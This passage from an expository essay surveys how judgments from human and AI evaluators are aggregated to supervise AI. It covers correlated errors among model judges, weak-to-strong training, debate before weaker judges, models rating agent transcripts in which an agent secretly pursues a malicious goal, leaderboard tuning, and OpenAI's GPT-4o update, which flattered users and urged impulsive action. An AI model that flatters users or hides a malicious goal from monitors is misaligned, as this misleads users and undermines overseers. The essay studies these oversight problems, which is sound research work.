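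A second measure is the number of people whose errors would be as varied as the models', regardless of how large the errors are. By this measure the panel was worth 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 people. On a separate set of 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models was worth 1.5 people by the first measure and 2.8 by the second. Li and colleagues warn against treating any of these numbers as a general rate at which models can replace people. A panel with varied errors can still represent human opinion poorly.

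### Whether choosing or mixing judges helps

A panel's mistakes do less damage when they are spread across several wrong options. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. According to Kohli's summary, they found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Two judges picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

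A developer who looks for judges who disagree more might end up with worse judges. Two judges who are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of two-option questions, while two who are each right 60% of the time can disagree on up to 80%. Li and colleagues cite an audit by Donghwan Kim (2026), *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, which separates the members' ability from their diversity when it examines what a majority vote gains. The distinction matters in their own data, where the ranking of same-size AlphaNLI panels by diversity had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.42 with the ranking by how well panels matched human opinion. After they adjusted for how far the individual members were from human opinion, the correlation rose to between 0.94 and 0.96.

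Careful selection can still improve a panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models on each of their four datasets and tried replacing one or two of them. In all eight cases, some replacement raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and its diversity by 25% to 56%. The new models ranked 15th or lower in accuracy, but they replaced models from the top six that had been duplicating each other's judgments. However, Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items, which tends to exaggerate such gains, and finding the right replacements requires an answer key.

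Letting different models talk to each other may be another way to use their diversity. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted the method of the Buenos Aires experiment to groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone. The three then tried to agree by exchanging messages, averaging seven words, for up to ten rounds.

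In the first task, models estimated from a photograph how many plastic disks a jar contained. The answers that groups of three models agreed on had an average squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of the same models' separate answers. Models that saw each other's numbers without discussing them improved less. The average of 12 groups' answers was also more accurate than the average of 36 separate answers, which suggests that discussion reduced some error that averaging could not.

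In another task, which resembled supervision more closely, the models read 50 records of an AI agent at work. In half of them, the agent was secretly pursuing a malicious goal. The suspicion ratings that the groups agreed on were more accurate than the average of the models' separate ratings for 19 of the 25 malicious records. None of the harmless records received an average rating above 3 out of 10, so the improvement did not come from rating every record as suspicious.

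Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion on either of the two tasks that included them. Mixed groups did gain, but in three of the four tasks the best single model was more accurate than the group. Google's model was best at counting disks and forecasting football matches, while Anthropic's was best at judging conference papers. Google's was also the worst at recognising malicious agents, so a developer who chose it for that task because it counted disks well would have chosen the least accurate model.

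### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Panel studies measure how well models judge a fixed set of items. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined what happens when a stronger model learns from a weaker one's judgments. Their method, which later researchers widely adopted, has three steps. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to establish how well it could do. The performance gap recovered is

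$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The experiments used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor and about a quarter with the smallest supervisor. Also rewarding GPT-4 during training for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the figure for the smallest supervisor to nearly 80%.

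The results were much worse on the task closest to human supervision, predicting which of ChatGPT's responses people would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap there, and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings may work poorly for systems much more capable than people.

Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, and began to learn its errors within a single pass through the data. To find out which errors do the most harm, Burns and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with science questions. They trained simple classifiers to judge a proposed answer from the internal numbers that a mid-sized model computes when it processes the question and answer. The classifiers acting as supervisors could use only some of these numbers, while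 the student classifier could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor's judgments exactly. It learned the supervisor's errors and was hardly more accurate.

They then flipped correct labels at random to make a set just as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. A student trained on this set was much more accurate than the labels in it. The supervisors' errors had depended on the question, unlike those in Rolnick and colleagues' image labels, and the student trained on the supervisors' labels had learned the errors as if they were part of the task.

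A student trained on thousands of examples already averages out much of the random error, even if only one evaluator labels each example. Pooling nine evaluators' judgments on every example repeats this averaging, although it may still help when examples are scarce.

### Adding more weak supervisors

Researchers have since tried to combine several weak supervisors whose errors differ. The simplest method that *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) describes is to calculate the student's training loss, a measure of how far its prediction is from a label, separately for each supervisor's label and then average the results. For the standard loss, $\mathcal{L}$, this is the same as pooling the labels first. If $f(x)$ is the student's prediction, $y_i$ is supervisor $i$'s label, and the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, then

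$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y_i\big)=\mathcal{L}\Big(f(x),\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\Big).$$

If seven of nine evaluators accept the wrong answer about Arthur, weighting their votes equally would train the student to predict acceptance with 78% probability. Treating the votes separately does not show the student that the two dissenters were right.

More elaborate methods train the supervisors to complement each other. *EnsemW2S* (2025) proves that the combined supervisors' training error falls exponentially with the number of supervisors, provided each one added is accurate enough. But measuring training error requires correct answers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the same improvement on questions whose answers nobody knows.

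*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows how much the extra supervisors contributed. Two copies of a model with 14 billion parameters debated whether an answer was right. Supervisor models with 7 billion parameters learned to judge answers with access to the debates, and a 14-billion-parameter student then trained on their labels. The researchers compared a single supervisor with two kinds of four-member team. In the first, all four supervisors read the same debate and differed only in the random choices made during their training. In the second, each read a different debate about the same question. The table gives the student's accuracy on questions about science (SciQ), short passages (BoolQ) and everyday situations (CosmosQA).

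| The student learned from | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, no debate | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| One supervisor with a debate | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Four supervisors, same debate | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Four supervisors, different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| Correct answers | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

Four supervisors that read the same debate raised the student's accuracy by at most 0.1 points compared with a single supervisor that read one debate. When each read a different debate, the gain was between 0.4 and 0.9 points. This fits Dietrich and List's model, in which extra jurors add little when they all have the same evidence. The differences are small, but the ceiling was only two to four points above what a supervisor not trained with debates scored on its own.

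The paper also reports that the full method recovered 70% of the gap on a fourth set, where the task was to predict which of two AI responses people preferred. This result means very little, because the supervisor scored 48.8% and the ceiling was 50.8%, on a task where guessing gets 50%.

### Debate in front of a weaker model

In that experiment, debate helped to train the supervisor, whereas other researchers have a weaker model read a debate and decide directly whether an answer is right. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tried this in mathematics, programming, logic and tasks involving images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the results as showing that debate had little or no advantage over a single adviser when the judge could see all the relevant information. The larger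 gains in earlier experiments came from tasks where debaters could quote a text that the judge could not read.

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions in which debate helps even when nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic present. The score averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

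| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked for itself, without and with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

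The last two changes could easily be due to chance, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and had little effect on how often the judge rejected right ones.

The successful pairings differed from the others in that the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. The last column shows how often the judge did some checking of its own in a sample of transcripts where its verdict was correct. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once it had a critic, and its critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings.

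One critique was enough, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser to argue for the proposer's solution did not close the gap. A reason to doubt the answer apparently helped the judge more than further argument did.

These experiments used single judges, and their results give some reason to doubt that a panel reading the same critique would do much better. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. If nine judges all follow one critic that closely, their majority will mostly repeat the critic's mistakes. Giving each judge a separate critique might avoid this, as the different debates did for the four supervisors, but copies of one critic may well overlook the same flaw.

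### How far the results carry over to people

Some of these findings would hold even if models did not resemble people. A developer who uses AI judges can apply the measured correlations directly to similar tasks. The warning about labels applies to both human and AI labels, because a student model can learn any error that follows a pattern it can represent.

An ordinary group of people might be worth more than two effective votes, because people's educations differ more than the text that models learn from. But people supervising an AI often read the same explanation from it, which could lead them to the same mistakes. By a rough estimate, the correlation between evaluators in Recchia and colleagues' study was only about 0.1 in one group but about 0.6 in the other, which is no lower than in the panels of AI judges. Nine people with the same AI assistant may therefore be no more independent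 than nine models.

The figures for the gap recovered may overstate how well human supervisors would do. Strong models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they could become very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, but nothing in their training teaches them to predict a small model's mistakes in the same way. Burns and colleagues found in most of their experiments that larger students copied their supervisors less than smaller ones did, but they point out that this might not hold with human supervisors. They also note that the strong models may have seen many of the tasks in their training text, which would make the right answers easier to draw out than knowledge no person has written down.

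People and models can also have different biases. All nine of Kohli's model judges tended to prefer whichever AI response came first, even though their instructions warned against it. The people in Schneiders and colleagues' experiments preferred legal advice from a language model when they did not know who had written it. A weak model might lack a tired rater's impatience or the misconceptions about law that people get from courtroom dramas, so a method that works with model judges could fail on human errors that the experiment never included.

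The debate results depend on what the judge can check. A model judging a logic puzzle can test a critic's objection against the examples in the puzzle, and a model judging code can work through a case where the program fails. A layperson who is told that Arthur's remark is not hearsay can't check the claim in a comparable way and may have to go by which side sounds more convincing. Elasky and colleagues did not test tasks where the judge lacks such a check.

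The finding about discussion has better support, since Navajas and colleagues had already shown the benefit in people. The experiments with models add a comparison with identical copies, which no experiment with people could include. If discussion helps only when participants bring different ideas, evaluators who have all just consulted the same assistant may gain little from it.

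## What mass ratings have done in deployed systems

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that AI researchers typically collect only three to five human ratings for each test item and treat the majority's answer as correct. A model's accuracy is then the share of items on which it matches the majority. Kohli's tests of AI judges also used the majority label as the answer key. Under this scoring, a model that makes the same mistake as most raters is marked correct.

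### How many raters a repeatable result needs

In the study that The Decoder describes, researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology examined how to divide a limited rating budget between items and raters. They built a simulator that imitates how people rated items in five real datasets on toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They used it to generate ratings for two models, one worse than the other by a known amount, then tried thousands of ways to divide the budget to see which reliably detected the difference.

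One to five raters per item were often too few for a repeatable comparison, and capturing the range of human opinion generally took more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough, but only if they were split between items and raters in a way that suited the measure. Many items with a few raters each worked better for measuring agreement with the majority, while fewer items with many more raters each worked better for measuring the whole spread of opinion.

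A formula for a simpler measure, a model's average rating, shows why more items can be worth more than more raters. With $N$ items and $K$ raters per item, its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between items and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between raters on one item. A fixed budget fixes $NK$, so only the first term can change, and it shrinks as items are added. If the two variances are 1 and 4, then 1,000 ratings give a standard error of 0.09 when spread over 200 items and 0.23 when spread over 20. But five ratings cannot show whether a tenth of the public objects to an answer. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison more reproducible.

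The formula also assumes that a rater's errors on different items are independent. In practice, the same people rate many items and bring their habits to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that differences between models look less statistically significant once these habits are taken into account, so establishing them requires a larger budget.

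These findings concern whether a second round of ratings would give the same result. In the Google study, the researchers knew which simulated model was worse because they had made it worse. The simulator started from human ratings, so it could not reveal a mistake that those ratings shared. Suppose 78% of people would accept the wrong answer about Arthur, roughly the same share as the seven in nine in the earlier example. Two panels of five would reach the same verdict 86% of the time, and two panels of 11 would do so 96% of the time. The larger panel's verdict is more repeatable, but it also approves the wrong answer more often, 98% of the time instead of 93%.

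Raters may also disagree because there is no single right answer. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They sorted the texts into two categories themselves, working separately, and had 13 language models and 165 crowd workers do the same from identical instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance:

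$$\alpha=1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

The adjustment for chance agreement matters when one label is rare. Two evaluators who agree on 95% of outputs score about 0.9 if each marks half of the outputs as wrong, but about 0.47 if each marks 5% as wrong.

Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less. The texts that divided the researchers also tended to divide the models and the crowd. Clearer instructions raised agreement among the researchers and between them and the models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that nobody should assume the human label is correct. A majority label alone hides this ambiguity, so they suggest using disagreement between models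 to choose which texts people should review.

The researchers' design had no answer key, so a misreading shared by people and models would also have produced high agreement. GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions and was one of the 13 models, which might have given the models an advantage. But the researchers got the same main results with three studies that came with their own detailed instructions.

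### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings in training an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

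The update included a new reward signal based on the clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so training on their clicks also rewards agreement. Counting more clicks does not remove this preference when many users share it.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different users, and the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive evaluation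 and A/B test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on the training signal because it relied on similar judgments from the same population. If users like being agreed with, their feedback will push training towards agreement, and they will then approve of the result in the A/B test. The testers were few and their feedback was vague, but unlike the users, they were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

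OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, early use, including users' feedback, had shown staff that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback therefore also helped expose the problem, although users who complain about a model's character are judging something different from users who rate a single pleasant answer.

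It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the clicks. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller account is more guarded. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may together have increased sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal that had held it in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had "likely" amplified this shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

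A made-up example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal takes two points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds three. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, flattery lowers the answer's score by $0.9\times2-0.1\times3=1.5$ points. At 40% the two effects cancel, and above that flattery raises the score. Users like flattery equally in every case, but training rewards it only when the main signal has too little weight to offset the thumbs signal.

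Neither account reports a version trained with every change except the thumbs signal, which would have isolated that signal's effect. OpenAI also had no answer key, and judged the update against its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. The case is good evidence that many favourable ratings can accompany behaviour a developer considers a failure, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused that behaviour.

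### Public preference rankings

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, turned votes from the public into a ranking that AI companies cite in their announcements. A visitor types a request and reads answers from two unnamed models, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the operators calculate scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of pairwise contests. If models $i$ and $j$ have scores $R_i$ and $R_j$, the probability that a visitor prefers $i$ is

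$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}.$$

The operators choose the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, whether or not the voters were right.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge a sample of the same contests and check the facts. The experts agreed with the visitors between 72% and 83% of the time, and with each other between 79% and 90%. The votes are therefore far from random, but many requests have no right answer, and a ranking built from thousands of votes will preserve any preferences the voters share.

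Length is one such preference. *Does Style Matter?*, which the operators published in 2024, added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model. Length mattered far more than lists, headings or bold text. Between two otherwise equal models, an answer with a one-standard-deviation advantage in relative length had about a 56% chance of winning instead of 50%. After the adjustment, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The operators later made the adjusted ranking the default.

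Correcting for length can penalise real quality, because a longer answer may be better for covering more. Correction also works only for features that somebody has thought to measure, and flattery and unwarranted certainty are much harder to measure than length.

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and cited a second-place score on the ranking. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had adapted for conversation, not the downloadable one. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the contests and changed their rules. When they tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. The difference in rank shows how far tuning can change a model's popularity, although the two versions may have differed in many ways. It doesn't show which version was more often correct, because no one had an answer key for the visitors' requests.

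Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking favoured large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and objected that companies could test many versions and publish only the best result. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the contests, which the companies could use to tune their models to the site. The operators disputed several figures and replied that their published policy let any developer test unreleased models.

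Some of the advantage from private testing is random error. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of ten points. The highest-scoring version will score about 20 points too high on average, which implies a 53% win rate against an equally good model. New votes after the release would remove this part of the advantage, but not the part that comes from selecting the version that best suits visitors' tastes, because the new voters share those tastes.

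### Notes that opposing raters accept

Community Notes attaches short corrections or added context to posts on the social network X. Volunteers propose the notes and rate each other's, and a note must meet a stricter rule than a majority vote before the public sees it. Since July 2025, X has also accepted notes written by AI systems, but only people may rate notes, so people still decide which ones are shown.

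A simple vote would favour whichever political side had more raters. X therefore looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Birdwatch*, which was the service's original name. A program predicts the rating that person $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $i_u$ is how generous the rater tends to be. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The program infers this scale from patterns of agreement in the ratings, without data on who is on the left or right. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product $f_uf_n$ is positive and raises the prediction. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint. Under the basic rule, X shows a note publicly if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

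Suppose there are two camps of raters, with 80% in the first, $\mu$ is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous. If we ignore the real program's penalties on large values, three notes might fare as follows.

| Note | First camp finding it helpful | Second camp finding it helpful | Simple vote | $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with one camp | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.3 |
| Fairly popular with both | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 |
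| Based on a misconception common to both | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.7 |

The one-sided note beats the fairly popular one in a simple vote, but X's rule shows the fairly popular note and not the one-sided one. X's rule can therefore filter out an error that one camp shares, even if that camp is much larger, which a majority vote can't do. But the note repeating the misconception ranks highest under both rules. People on the left and the right have presumably watched the same courtroom dramas, so a note that repeats the usual mistake about hearsay could easily pass. X's rule can also withhold a true note, because the one-sided note still scores 0.3 if it is an accurate correction that the second camp doesn't want to hear.

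Outside checks on accuracy are more informative than the ratings. In *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, Matthew Allen, Nimit Desai and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccination against medical evidence and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. The result is encouraging, but it covers only notes that X displayed on one subject. It does not show how many accurate notes the rating rule kept from being displayed. The volunteers may also have written mostly accurate notes to begin with, in which case the rule accounts for only part of the accuracy.

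More depends on the raters when AI writes the notes, because a developer can adjust the AI until its notes pass. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which staff at X helped to write, proposes training AI writers on the community's ratings. It also warns that polished but misleading notes could pass more often if what raters find helpful differs from what is accurate. Such training would push the AI toward notes like the one in the third row of the table above.

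*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a three-month trial on the live service. The researchers used more than 100,000 ratings to compare about 1,600 notes written by an AI system with about 1,300 that people had written on the same posts. Raters with different political viewpoints gave the AI's notes better ratings. Because AI and human notes had reached raters at different times, the researchers also compared ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI's notes still rated higher. The AI's notes may have been more accurate, or they may only have been clearer and more neutral in tone. The trial measured success by ratings, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

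### Mathematicians and proof checkers

In mathematics, an AI's output can sometimes be tested without relying on human approval. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems or groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Human readers have to check the others.

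Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third of the results have formal proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, put the share at about 42% of the main results by late November. The two figures may measure different things, and OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs over time. By either figure, people still had to check more than half of the results by reading them.

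Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, some to repair proofs or correct statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he expected people to find more errors.

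Reports conflict about who found the sign error. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found it. If the second account is right, this error is weak evidence of how well a community of expert readers catches mistakes.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is only 0.4%, but the number of errors found depends on how hard people have looked. If readers had found one in 20 of the fatal errors by then, there would be about 60 in total. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without formal proofs.

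Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Experts who give up on a paper have not judged it, so a lack of reported errors can't be counted as a vote in its favour.

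International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant. If the model had solved 350 of those problems and written a wrong but convincing proof for 1% of the rest, about 36 wrong proofs would look like successes, making up more than 9% of the apparent solutions. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate this risk.

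A formal proof protects against convincing mistakes because a computer checks it, and how persuasive it sounds doesn't affect the result. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what the announcement claims, and several people can get that wrong together. People can easily share a misunderstanding of what a result means even when the mathematics is correct. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a website, and other researchers at the company repeated the claim. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, corrected them by explaining that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature.

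Results announced separately from the 722 manuscripts show the same division of labour. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, but by a different argument, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who read the paper would therefore be checking an argument that the computer had not checked.

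OpenAI's next major claim, in October, was that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Five outside physicists examined the Lean code and accepted it on November 10. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the formal statement corresponded to the problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disagrees about the statement, arguing in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes the weak form of existence that OpenAI proved. His objection does not affect the computer's check of the proof, so the five experts could be right that the code proves a theorem about Yang–Mills theory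 and still have accepted too generous a description of it.

The strongest confirmation so far is of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20 in 17 million lines of Lean, produced with the company's Claude model. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They had run several independent checking programs on it, some in different programming languages, which guards against a fault in any one of them.

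One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this, since it says that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2. So if the certified proof of the hypothesis is right, the manuscript's conclusion is true, though its own argument could still contain a mistake. A developer scoring only final answers would mark the manuscript correct whether or not it did.

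Formal checking also provides a rare test of what expert readers had already accepted. Quanta Magazine reports that the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages and which no one person had fully understood. The company said it had found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Mathematicians had missed those errors, but their collective judgment of the theorem was right. They had also used the theorem in other work for decades, and a false result might have led to visible contradictions there. Readers of the October manuscripts had less than two months and far more papers than they could follow.
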